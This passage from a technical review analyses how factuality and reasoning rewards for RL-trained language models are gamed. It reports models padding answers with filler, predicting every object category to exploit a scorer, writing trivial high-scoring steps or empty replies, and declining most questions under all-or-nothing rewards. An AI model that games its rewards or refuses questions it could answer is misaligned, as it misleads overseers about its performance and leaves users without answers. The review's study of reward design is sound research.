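During training, another check determines whether the answer agrees with each checklist item, contradicts it or leaves it out. Checklist recall is the share of all items that the answer gets right, and checklist precision is the share it gets right among those it addresses. A third term, truthfulness, is the average score that a small model gives to all the claims in the answer. That small model was trained on the supported and refuted claims in step 3. The model being trained still controls the denominator of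 this average, so it can raise the score with filler. KLCF also adds a length penalty that discourages very long answers.

This checklist doesn't push the model to guess at facts it has never known. But it includes only facts that came up in at least one of eight attempts and that Wikipedia supports, so full marks for recall mean only that the model said what it could already say.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, with different combinations of these terms. They tested it on LongWiki, which asks questions based on Wikipedia articles, and on LongFact. In the table, recall is measured against a fixed number of supported claims, not against the checklist, and the win rate comes from comparisons with the untrained model:

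| Reward | LongWiki recall (%) | LongWiki precision (%) | LongFact recall (%) | LongFact precision (%) | LongFact win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 66.1 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 68.5 | – |
| Checklist terms only | 67.8 | 42.4 | 72.9 | 67.2 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9 | 72.4 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 36.8 |
| All three | 68.1 | 55.2 | 77.6 | 70.4 | 94.6 |

With all three terms, precision and recall rose on both tests. The high win rates are less impressive because the untrained model had no instruction training and worked from ten example answers in its prompt. But KLCF also helped Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which already followed instructions well, raising its LongFact recall from 41.2 to 68.6 percent and its precision from 78.8 to 80.8 percent.

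Li and colleagues describe the truthfulness-only model as too conservative, which fits LongWiki, where recall fell by 29 points, but fits the other tests less well. LongFact recall rose slightly, and recall on Factory, the set of difficult questions, went from 23.9 percent before training to 24.3 percent after. The model made about as many supported claims there as before, with better precision, yet it won only 15.3 percent of comparisons. One explanation is that it replaced specific facts with safe generalities, as the precision-trained models in the earlier experiments seem to have done.

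### Adding the parts instead of averaging them harmonically

KLCF's reward is a weighted sum, not an F1. In the best version, checklist recall and checklist precision each have a weight of one quarter, and truthfulness has a weight of one half. A sum doesn't block extreme omission the way F1, a harmonic mean, does.

Suppose the checklist has 20 items. An answer that states one of them correctly, and nothing else, has a recall of 0.05, a checklist precision of 1 and a truthfulness near 1. It scores about 0.76 before the smaller terms for style, format and length are added. A fuller answer that gets 14 items right, contradicts two and leaves out four, with an average truthfulness of 0.7, scores lower, at 0.74 before those terms. Under F1, computed from checklist recall and checklist precision, the one-fact answer would score 0.10 and the fuller answer 0.78.

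Recall nevertheless rose in training, probably because, as suggested earlier for precision rewards, a model that usually writes long answers almost never tries a one-fact answer. Among long answers, getting one more of 20 checklist items right adds 0.0125 to the reward through recall alone. Recall might not rise for a model that started out with very short answers.

It also isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the checklist. Li and colleagues used several rewards to train a second starting model, one that had learned from another model's outputs. A FActScore reward lowered its LongWiki recall from 50.3 to 47.2 percent. Adding the number of claims to that reward raised recall to 61.6 percent, and KLCF raised it to 66.3. The last two rewards nearly tied on the other tests, with F1 scores of 68.5 and 69.2 percent on LongFact and 24.7 and 24.2 percent on Factory. KLCF's answers had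 somewhat higher win rates with the judge, at 79.3 against 70.3 percent on LongFact and 66.5 against 61.5 percent on Factory. These F1 scores count any supported claim, relevant or not, so the win rates are a better measure of any advantage from a checklist.

### A checklist of questions

For images, the checklist can consist of questions. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter captioner with two separate rewards. The *completeness* reward is the share of five sampled questions about the image that a judge model can answer correctly from the caption alone. Four vision-language models wrote the questions, leaving about ten per training image after filtering. For the *correctness* reward, a program splits the caption into at most five statements, and a judge that sees the image scores each from 0 to 1. The reward is the average score.

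Tang and colleagues tested the rewards separately and together on charts and on images containing text. The completeness columns below give the share of test questions that a judge could answer from the caption, and the correctness columns give the result of a hallucination check:

| Reward | Charts, completeness | Charts, correctness | Text, completeness | Text, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
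| None (untrained) | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding correctness alone lowered completeness by almost ten points on images containing text, but did not lower it on charts. Rewarding completeness alone had a much weaker effect on correctness, lowering it by 0.4 points on one set and raising it by 1.3 on the other. Oddly, it also lowered completeness itself on images containing text, which suggests that some of these differences are noise or that the training questions covered text poorly. The model trained with the combined reward beat the untrained model on all four measures.

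The paper has better evidence elsewhere that recall needs to be paired with precision. Across nine datasets, CapRL, an earlier captioner trained only to make questions answerable, scored higher than its base model on completeness (51.1 percent against 45.8) but lower on correctness (66.9 against 67.8). Tang and colleagues also plot a training run in which correctness drops markedly in the later stages while the reward keeps rising. They explain that the captioner adds details that no question covers. A reward for recall doesn't penalize those details when they are wrong, just as a reward for precision doesn't penalize omissions.

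The completeness reward has a weight of 0.05 and the correctness reward 0.95. Answering one more of the five sampled questions adds 0.01 to the total. If one of five statements goes from entirely right to entirely wrong, the total drops by 0.19, more than all five questions can add. So completeness mainly affects how captions rank when they are about equally correct. That may still be enough to affect training, because Tang and colleagues found that hallucinations are sparse, and standard GRPO's rescaling enlarges small differences in reward.

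### A target number of claims

In 2024, Wei and colleagues, who built SAFE, proposed a version of recall that doesn't need a list of the facts a response should contain. The designer sets a target of K supported claims, and recall is S/K, capped at 1, where S is the number of supported claims in the response. *F1@K* is the harmonic mean of this recall and ordinary precision.

With K = 20, the engineer's biography has an F1@20 of 0.47. Deleting the five doubtful claims lowers it to 0.40, so the score still discourages that omission. But any supported claim counts toward the target, so adding ten supported filler claims raises precision, recall and F1@20 to 0.85. If the model instead adds the five needed facts it left out, it has 12 supported claims out of 15 and an F1@20 of only 0.69. When recall is measured against the full list of twelve needed facts, the padded answer scores lower, with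 an F1 of 0.69 against 0.89 for the complete one.

F1@K can reward padding even more than precision does. Filler doesn't raise the precision of an answer that has no errors, but it can raise the answer's F1@K. An answer with five claims and no errors scores 0.40 on F1@20, and adding fifteen filler claims raises that to a perfect 1.0. An answer made up of twenty filler claims, with no information about the engineer, would also score 1.0.

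K also determines how much F1@K rewards guessing. Until the answer has K supported claims, F1@K equals 2S/(T + K), so a new claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is above S/(T + K). The untrained Llama model that Amatya and colleagues tested averaged 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6 per biography. With those counts, the bar is 0.25 when K = 20 and 0.09 when K = 100, so at the higher target the model gains by adding a claim that has a one-in-ten chance of being supported. Once the answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise any further and the bar jumps to the answer's precision, so only claims with a better chance than that still raise the expected score.

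### Training on F1@100

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, trained models with this score after noting that precision alone is easy to exploit. Their method, FactAlign, counts an answer as desirable if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence as desirable only if all its claims are supported. The training algorithm, KTO, needs only these labels and not pairs of answers. Huang and Chen repeated the process three times with fresh answers and mixed in general preference data. (The formula for recall in the paper counts all claims toward K, including unsupported ones. This may be a misprint, since Wei and colleagues' version counts only supported claims.)

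Their test prompts asked for as many details and examples as possible. The last two columns below are estimates from the average number of claims and the precision:

| Model | F1@100 (%) | Precision (%) | Claims | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 61.7 | 77.4 | 66.8 | 52 | 15 |
| Gemma-2B + FactAlign | 86.5 | 79.6 | 135.1 | 108 | 28 |
| Phi3-Mini | 66.9 | 74.4 | 81.5 | 61 | 21 |
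| Phi3-Mini + FactAlign | 82.3 | 78.3 | 106.7 | 84 | 23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0 | 71.9 | 121.5 | 87 | 34 |
| Llama-3-8B + FactAlign | 87.3 | 78.5 | 132.6 | 104 | 29 |

Gemma's F1@100 rose by 25 points mostly because it wrote twice as much. Precision rose by only two points, and the number of unsupported claims nearly doubled. Llama, which already wrote long answers, gained mainly in precision and made fewer unsupported claims. Both ended up slightly above the target of 100 supported claims. That may be a coincidence, because an answer with a precision of 0.8 needs only about 71 supported claims to pass the 0.75 threshold.

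Nobody checked how many of Gemma's extra claims were filler. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of helpfulness, rose from 4.41 to 5.70 out of 10, which is some evidence that it hadn't learned only to pad. But the general preference data could have caused that improvement, and MT-Bench doesn't test the same kind of answer. When Huang and Chen removed the general data, precision fell to 65.7 percent after one round of training, and the model often wrote repetitive text, which they attributed to overfitting.

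Amatya and colleagues also tested the Llama checkpoint that Huang and Chen had released. It beat its base model by 2.7 points of F1@100, with almost the same number of claims (45.2 against 46.0). Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0, so on these prompts the gain didn't come from writing more. The team also retrained Gemma-2B without the general data, and its F1@100 fell by 2.6 points. The answers became shorter but had more claims per hundred words (10.0 instead of 7.7), and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones. This time, the share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33 to 19 percent.

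### Who chooses K?

A hundred claims is a lot for most questions. In VeriScore, Song and colleagues instead set K to the median number of claims that the tested models make in a given domain. This adapts K to the subject, but it also makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the test.

Amatya and colleagues measured how much the choice of K matters by scoring the same answers with the values of K that different groups of models produced. For biographies, K was 5 in a group that contained five versions of FAITH, whose answers are only a few words long, and 29 when they scored a single model alone. The untrained model's F1@K on biographies fell from 0.442 with K = 5 to 0.331 with K = 29, although its answers were the same. On Alpaca-Fact, its score fell from 0.684 to 0.574. The order of the models that answered at length stayed the same on biographies, so comparisons within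 one group are safer than comparisons between papers. Small differences are still fragile, since raising K from 20 to 23 on biographies eliminated FactGRPO's one significant gain.

Chen and colleagues refused to use this form of recall. They call K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and argue that the median doesn't reflect how many claims a complete answer would contain. They also object that recall could exceed 1, though Song and colleagues' formula caps it. Chen and colleagues report the number of supported claims instead. This removes the arbitrary target, but a raw count gives filler full credit too.

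A relevance filter changes recall as well as precision. On Alpaca-Fact, the untrained model had 19.9 supported claims per answer, and Amatya and colleagues' filter removed 4.0 of them as irrelevant. With K = 19, recall fell from 0.681 to 0.586 and F1@K from 0.615 to 0.500. The filter wrongly removes some claims that belong in the answer, so the true drop is probably smaller.

### Extra boxes that cost nothing

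The way a score combines precision and recall can leave room for padding even when the reference list is complete. *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to detect objects. The model receives an image and a list of objects, some of which aren't in the image, and must draw a labeled box around each one it finds. Annotators had already marked every correct box.

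The obvious reward was *mean average precision* (mAP), the standard score for detectors. For each category, the scorer ranks the predicted boxes by confidence, goes down the list, and records the precision so far at each box that matches a new object. Average precision is roughly the sum of these values divided by the number of real objects, and mAP is the average over categories.

Suppose a photo has three dogs, and the detector's first two boxes each find a different one. Average precision is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. The detector then adds ten guesses at the end of its list. If all ten miss, average precision is still 0.67, because it only includes precision at boxes that find a new dog. If the tenth guess finds the third dog, precision at that point is 3/12, and average precision rises to (1 + 1 + 0.25)/3, or 0.75. Low-ranked guesses can therefore raise the score but not lower it. F1 would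 fall from 0.80 to 0.40 even if the tenth guess found the third dog.

It is uncertain how far this explains what happened in training, because Shen and colleagues gave every box the same confidence when they calculated average precision in their tests. If training did the same and the scorer kept tied boxes in the order the model listed them, the later boxes would count as low-ranked. Shen and colleagues identify a more specific loophole. The official COCO scorer skips any category that isn't in the image, so predicting a cat in a photo with no cats doesn't lower the score. The model could therefore collect more reward by predicting every category on the list.

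The model learned to do this, and its outputs became very long during training, particularly with a looser version of the reward and no penalty for drifting from the original model. They contained many duplicate boxes, both right and wrong, and still earned a fairly high mAP. On a COCO test where the prompt listed all 80 categories and the scorer could no longer skip any of them, the model trained on mAP scored 11.8 mAP, down from 14.2 before training.

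Shen and colleagues then multiplied mAP by the number of real boxes divided by the number of predicted boxes, a factor capped at 1. In the example with three dogs, the detector with two boxes keeps its score of 0.67, while the one with twelve boxes falls from 0.75 to 0.19. When a detector has found every object, the factor equals its precision, so it restores the penalty for extra boxes that average precision leaves out.

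With this reward, the model scored 21.1 on the COCO test, and its outputs stayed short. It also began to work out which objects were present before drawing boxes. Shen and colleagues warn that the penalty can make a model more cautious and lower its recall slightly. In their results, though, recall rose with training for all three model sizes, from 33.8 to 43.8 percent for the smallest and from 47.6 to 48.7 percent for the largest. The penalty works because annotators had counted the objects in every training image. For a biography, the designer would have to choose that number, which is the same problem as choosing K.

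## Would plain counts work better?

F1@K, checklists and box counts all require someone to decide how much a good answer should contain. A plain count doesn't, and it has no denominator to inflate. The engineer's biography has three errors in ten claims. If the model adds ninety correct filler claims, the error rate drops from 30 percent to 3 percent, but a reward that subtracts one point per error stays at −3.

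A reward that only subtracts a point for each error gives an empty answer the maximum score, 0. A claim with probability p of being right loses 1 − p points on average and can never gain any, so the model scores best by omitting every claim it isn't certain of. If the checker also counts inconclusive searches as errors, as VeriScore does, even a true claim loses a point when the search can't confirm it.

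Counting correct claims goes wrong in the other direction. Any claim with a chance of being right adds to the expected score, even a one-in-ten guess. Three fillers raise the engineer's biography from 7 to 10, exactly as much as correcting its three errors, and the hundredth filler is worth as much as the first. A single long answer can also dominate a GRPO group. If four answers have 7, 8, 9 and 60 supported claims, the mean is 21, and training reinforces only the one with 60. A logarithm, as in the detail bonus described earlier, makes each extra filler worth less but never worth nothing. (A designer can also combine the two counts by subtracting an error penalty for each wrong claim.)

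### One error and the score is zero

An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 to an answer without errors and 0 to any other. If the claims are independent, the expected reward is the product of their probabilities of being correct. Adding a claim multiplies that product by the new claim's probability, so padding can't raise the expected reward. It doesn't lower it either if the checker always accepts the filler. But if the checker accepts only 97 percent of true filler claims, adding twenty of them cuts the chance of a perfect score to at most 54 percent.

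An all-or-nothing reward creates more pressure to omit claims than a fraction does. Suppose an answer has ten claims, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being right. Dropping half of them leaves expected precision at 0.9, so a fraction-based reward stays the same, but the expected all-or-nothing reward rises from 0.35 to 0.59. However, once an answer contains one error, further errors don't lower the all-or-nothing reward.

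In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested such a reward, called Binary RAR (for "retrieval-augmented reward"), on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, a larger model compared the whole answer with the most relevant passages, without splitting it into claims. The answer scored 0 if the larger model found a contradiction and 1 if it didn't. Statements that the passages neither supported nor contradicted didn't lower the score, so the reward didn't penalize obscure true statements, but it also missed some fabricated ones.

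They compared this with a VeriScore reward, using GRPO for both. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model are below. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the answers to general instructions:

| Reward | Wrong claims, biographies (%) | Wrong claims, second factual test (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 76.2 | 47.6 | 54.7 |
| VeriScore fraction | 51.7 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
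| Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 53.9 |

Binary RAR reduced errors slightly more than the fraction did. It barely lowered the AlpacaEval score, while the fraction lowered it by over 12 points. However, the description of the VeriScore baseline does not mention a judge term, and in the Llama experiments such a term reversed much of this kind of drop.

The biographies became much shorter. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5. This is omission, but nearly all of the claims the model removed were wrong. Cutting the same number at random would have left about four correct claims.

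Short questions gave a similar result. Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a right answer, so a model that declined every question would earn the maximum. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the trained model declined 55 percent of the time. The published rates imply that right answers fell from about 20 to 18 per hundred questions, and wrong ones from 71 to 27.

### What kept the answers from collapsing?

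This restraint also depended partly on the drift penalty that Chen, Asai and colleagues used. With a coefficient of 0.003 the answers stayed informative, but with 0.001 the model earned its reward by writing brief, uninformative ones. This was presumably the smaller model, since the main run of the larger one used 0.001. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any general test fell by more than 10 percent. It is unclear how that rule applied to the VeriScore run, which lost 23 percent on AlpacaEval.

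*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* used no drift penalty, and its all-or-nothing reward made biographies much shorter. The contrast between the two experiments is consistent with the result from the weaker coefficient, though they also differ in other ways.

Three variants of Binary RAR help to show what the all-or-nothing rule contributes:

- Scoring the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict brought back padding. The model made correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.
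- Giving 1 to answers with a VeriScore above 0.5 and 0 to the rest also lowered general quality. A reward can be binary and still rest on a fraction. An answer with 4 supported claims out of 9 fails this test, for example, but passes after two fillers.
- Asking the verifier for a rating from 0 to 10 led the model to exploit the verifier's taste in style.

All of these variants change more than the denominator, since the first two also split the answer into claims. But the first defines an error almost the same way as Binary RAR, so it is fairly direct evidence that dividing by the number of claims invites padding.

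### A stricter test of the same idea

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found a more serious drawback. Their all-or-nothing reward is zero if any sentence is unsupported, even if the check was only inconclusive. They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In early runs with the Llama model, answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, so they added a fixed penalty for very short answers.

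They also trained each model on coverage alone. That reward, a form of checklist recall, ignores errors and resembles a count of correct claims with an upper limit. The table averages their results over three test sets and two judge models:

| Model | Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence (%) | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 25 | 0.48 | 16 |
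| Qwen3-4B | All-or-nothing | 55 | 0.43 | 13 |
| Qwen3-4B | Coverage only | 13 | 0.71 | 38 |
| Llama 8B | None | 27 | 0.47 | 21 |
| Llama 8B | All-or-nothing | 64 | 0.29 | 10 |
| Llama 8B | Coverage only | 20 | 0.69 | 36 |

The all-or-nothing reward more than doubled the share of fully supported answers, but it also cut the Llama model's coverage by almost 40 percent and its number of factual sentences by half. Rewarding coverage improved coverage but produced much longer answers with more errors.

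These averages omit a fourth set, biographies written from memory. On that set, coverage for Qwen3-4B fell from about 0.39 to below 0.05 under every reward, including the one for coverage. That looks more like a difference in how the untrained model was tested than an effect of any reward. With this set included, as in the published averages, Qwen3-4B's coverage under the all-or-nothing reward falls from 0.459 to 0.334. (The published summary also appears to swap the Llama model's all-or-nothing results with those of another reward, but the two are similar.)

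The all-or-nothing reward also hurt performance on tasks with little to check. Qwen3-4B's win rate on creative-writing prompts fell from 20.8 to 10.8 percent, perhaps because training had made the model more cautious in general.

### When almost every answer fails

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all score zero. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows how often this can happen. Its pass/fail reward required an answer to meet a whole checklist, and only 21 of 6,000 answers did. One answer with a normalized score of 0.92 got zero, the same as a useless answer. The trainer drew six answers per prompt, so at least 97 percent of the groups contained no passing answer. With partial credit, 62 percent of answers scored above zero.

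This test measured completeness as well as accuracy, so it was harder to pass than a check for errors. With factuality rewards, the easiest way for a model to stop getting zeros is to write less, because short answers are most likely to pass. Luo and colleagues, who used Binary RAR as a baseline, describe its signal as sparse but robust.

### Adding up the steps

A *process reward model* scores each step of a mathematical solution for correctness. If the trainer adds up these scores, every step that looks correct raises the total reward, as every correct claim does in a plain count. Mathematical reasoning is a good test of such sums because a program can check the final answer independently of the step scores.

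Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried this with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and PPO in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. A correct final answer earned 5 points and each step up to 1, so six trivial steps scoring 0.9 each were worth more than solving the problem.

The model learned to write long strings of such steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it produced "Understand pattern" (0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Establish formula" (0.96), and went on until the steps were single words and an emoji. The total came to 146.42. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was:

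| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 24.90 |
| Final answer only | 30.58 |
| Final answer + summed step scores | 11.16 |
| Final answer + step scores with Clip | 30.30 |
| Final answer + step scores with Delta | 30.68 |
| Final answer + step scores with both | 31.44 |

The 11.16 is from the first of five passes through the data, because performance deteriorated further after that.

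*Clip* and *Delta* are two ways to limit the sum. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so steps at or above the threshold earn nothing and steps below it lose points. This makes the sum closer to a count of errors than a count of correct steps. The model still has to reach the final answer to earn its 5 points, so writing nothing isn't its best option.

Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets no reward, and the one before it gets its full score. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, their rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.8, which add up to 0.9. The total always equals the first step's score, so extra steps can't raise it.

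The fixes mainly prevented harm, since using both beat training on the final answer alone by less than a point. The difference was similarly small for most of the other five models that Gao and colleagues trained, and one of them did slightly worse with the fixes.

Dividing the sum by the number of steps removes the reward for length alone, but repeating a high-scoring step can still raise the average by diluting the lower scores. In a test on artificial solutions, repeating the last sentence ("The answer is: 110") enough times gave a higher average than the correct solution had.

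### Keeping only the worst step

A chain of reasoning fails if one step fails, which suggests scoring it by its weakest step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) built a method called PURE on this idea in *Stop Summation*. It gives low-scoring steps so much weight that the total is close to the minimum score. Adding a good step can't raise the minimum, so there is no incentive to repeat trivial steps.

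They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems, one of them using summed scores. The summed version collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average on five mathematics tests was around 30 percent, down from 39.5 before training. In their example, the sum made introductory "thinking" steps more likely and wrong solution steps less likely, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them. Wrong steps had negative scores here, so a sum can fail even when it subtracts points for errors.

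The minimum stayed stable for over 200 steps. Its best checkpoint averaged 48.3 percent, the same as training on final answers alone. (The paper gives 49.3, but the five scores it lists average 48.3.) It also reached the same accuracy on one test in about 30 percent of the training steps. Adding known final answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3, though nearly all of the gain came from one small contest set, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5.

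Like the other rewards that can't be padded, the minimum eventually rewarded saying almost nothing. At training step 270, the reward rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model, which processes text from left to right, gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. This happened in every run that used only process scores, and Cheng and colleagues controlled it by using the known answers.

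Another variant made the number of steps matter again by comparing each answer with the average score per step of the others in its group. That penalized answers with more steps, so the model learned to put everything into one very long step. It could do this only because it decided where steps began and ended.

A factuality reward could score an answer by its least supported claim. This would give more gradual feedback than an all-or-nothing reward, but deleting the weakest claim would always raise the score unless several claims tied for weakest.

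### Dilution in the training loss

Dilution can return even if the reward is immune to it. GRPO adjusts every token in an answer based on the answer's score relative to its group. The standard version divides this adjustment by the number of tokens in the answer.

Take two wrong answers with a relative score of −1, one with 100 tokens and one with 1,000, and two right answers of the same lengths with a relative score of +1. The last column divides every answer by the same constant instead, here 1,000:

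| Answer | Per token, divided by own length | Per token, divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.001 |

With the usual division, each token in the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty that a token in the short one gets. If both answers contain the same false sentence of 20 tokens, that sentence gets a total penalty of 0.2 in the short answer and 0.02 in the long one. Padding therefore reduces the penalty on the error, even though both answers get the same reward. Among right answers, training instead favors the short one.

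Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) while studying why models write increasingly long solutions during training, which many researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), uses a constant divisor and also stops dividing by the spread of scores in the group.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compares GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, but under Dr. GRPO they leveled off. Wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. Because Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation of rewards as well as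 the division by answer length, this comparison can't show how much of the change came from removing the length division alone.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also supports the explanation. It found that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers, as expected from the bias. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its experiments with the corrected loss and found the same performance trends, which suggests that the correction affects length more than ability.

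The bias probably isn't the main reason DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that started this debate, writes very long solutions. Dividing by length should have lengthened its wrong answers more than its right ones. But figures from Liu and colleagues show that its wrong answers were 7.9 times as long as the base model's, and its right answers 8.0 times as long.

Switching algorithms may not remove the division by answer length. PPO's published formula doesn't include it, but all five open-source PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues examined did. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for people who train models, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep getting longer but not more accurate.

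In the factuality experiments on Llama, the incentive to pad answers with safe claims most likely came from the reward, because Amatya and colleagues identify the algorithm there as Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide the loss by answer length. Binary RAR did use the standard division, and its answers still became shorter, so the reward's incentive to omit claims must have outweighed any protection the loss gave to long wrong answers.

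## Does scoring each claim separately fix it?

A per-claim score gives each claim its own points and adds them up. In its basic form, it is

reward = total value of the correct claims − c × number of wrong claims

where c is the error penalty. A correct, relevant claim has a value of 1, and a filler claim has a value of 0. The score therefore combines the two plain counts, of correct claims and of errors, but pays nothing for filler.

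With c = 2, the engineer's biography scores 7 − 6 = 1. Adding ten filler claims leaves the score at 1, while correcting the three errors raises it to 10. Deleting the three wrong claims along with two correct ones raises it to 5, so omission can still raise the score. But whether it does now depends on c, which reflects how much the reader minds errors. With c = 0.5, the same deletion lowers the score from 5.5 to 5.

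A claim with value v and probability p of being right adds pv − c(1 − p) points on average. This expression doesn't include S or T, so the claim adds the same amount in a short answer as in a long one. An error always loses c points, so adding more text can't dilute the penalty. Including a claim raises the expected score only if p is above c/(v + c), which is c/(1 + c) when v is 1. With c = 2, a minor detail worth half a point needs a more than 80 percent chance of being right. Filler has a value of 0, so its threshold is 1. With the same c, filler that the checker accepts 97 percent of the time loses 0.06 points on average.

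All of this assumes that the scorer can recognize filler. Suppose it counts one filler claim in ten as a useful fact. Fifty filler claims that are certain to be true then add about five points, as much as five real facts, and the next fifty add another five. With a fraction, each extra filler claim adds less than the one before, and the score can't pass 1. A sum has no such limit, so it requires a scorer that is better at recognizing filler.

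### Training on a sum of claims

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) describes an early version of claim-by-claim scoring. The method gives each correct statement a positive reward and each false or unverifiable one a negative reward. A separate informativeness reward increases with the number of statements in a sentence and how informative they are.

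Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward close to the basic form. In their method, CURE, the model lists claims with a confidence for each, and a later step turns the list into prose. A correct claim earns 0.4 points and a wrong one loses 0.6. Apart from scale, this is the basic form with c = 1.5, so adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 60 percent likely to be correct. The total for S correct claims out of T is S − 0.6T. This is the same kind of sum as in Dinkelbach's method, except that the bar stays at 60 percent instead of rising as the model improves.

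A supported filler claim would earn 0.4 points, like any other supported claim. Liu and Wang therefore have a language model rate each answer for relevance, for whether its claims are checkable, and for consistency with the answering model's reasoning. If any rating is too low or the format is wrong, the whole answer scores −1. This can penalize an answer that is mostly filler, but an answer that passes still earns points for any supported filler it contains.

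The −1 also creates an odd incentive on hard questions. An answer with 20 claims, 9 of them correct, scores 9 − 12 = −3, so a malformed answer would score higher. That accuracy is realistic, since the untrained model got 45.7 percent of its claims right on biographies.

The per-claim reward was added in the last training stage, after one that taught the model to state its confidence accurately. It raised accuracy from 82.5 to 84.4 percent on FactBench, a set of varied requests for information, and by about one point or less on LongFact and biographies. Most of CURE's overall gain came from earlier stages. The reward made a larger difference in runs that skipped the confidence stage. Rewarding both correct claims and accurate confidence led to 83.9 percent accuracy on FactBench, compared with 78.5 percent when only accurate confidence was rewarded.

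The finished model also beat Chen and colleagues' published results on all three tests, by 7 to 19 points. That lead is harder to interpret, because CURE's accuracy is based on claims the model listed itself, while VeriScore extracted the claims from the other answers.

### How CORE finds the filler

CORE, the filter that Jiang and colleagues proposed after showing how well trivial text can score, works on individual claims. It sits between the step that extracts claims and the step that checks them:

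1. The designer writes a short list of things that are true of nearly any subject. For biographies, the list includes "is a person", "breathes", "has some abilities" and "somebody knows" the subject.
2. A small model estimates how likely each extracted claim is, given each statement on the list. The claim's weight is −log of the highest of these probabilities. With natural logarithms, a claim that is 95 percent likely gets a weight of 0.05, and one that is 1 percent likely gets 4.6.
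3. CORE subtracts a small constant from every weight, so claims that follow directly from the list end up below zero. It can also set the weight to zero if the claim comes from an irrelevant sentence.
4. An optimizer selects the claims with the highest total weight, on the condition that no selected claim entails another. It must also keep enough claims that really follow from the original text.
5. The usual checker verifies only the selected claims, and the score is the share of them that it supports.

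Suppose the extractor finds "the engineer designed a bridge in Leeds in 1852", "the engineer designed a bridge" and "the engineer was a person". The first entails the other two, so keeping it rules out counting them. The optimizer keeps the first, which has the highest weight. If the year is wrong, the whole statement counts as wrong, and the true part about designing a bridge gets no credit.

The same rule keeps a model from earning credit by listing alternatives. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a text stating that a coin lands heads and tails. An extractor takes that combined claim from the text, along with "heads" and "tails" as separate claims. If only one of the two is true, CORE selects the combined claim and gives the text 0 instead of 50 percent.

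They applied CORE to the normal, trivial and repetitive texts from their earlier experiment. The biographies and geography texts below use FActScore and the medical answers use SAFE:

| Text | Biographies, without CORE (%) | With CORE (%) | Geography, without CORE (%) | With CORE (%) | Medicine, without CORE (%) | With CORE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0 | 49.6 | 79.9 | 78.3 | 83.4 | 71.3 |
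| Mistral, trivial | 83.0 | 36.2 | 86.7 | 53.7 | 83.6 | 4.2 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 | 84.9 | 32.7 | 87.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2 | 0.7 | 75.8 | 1.7 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 | 80.7 | 1.2 | 39.5 | 0.1 |

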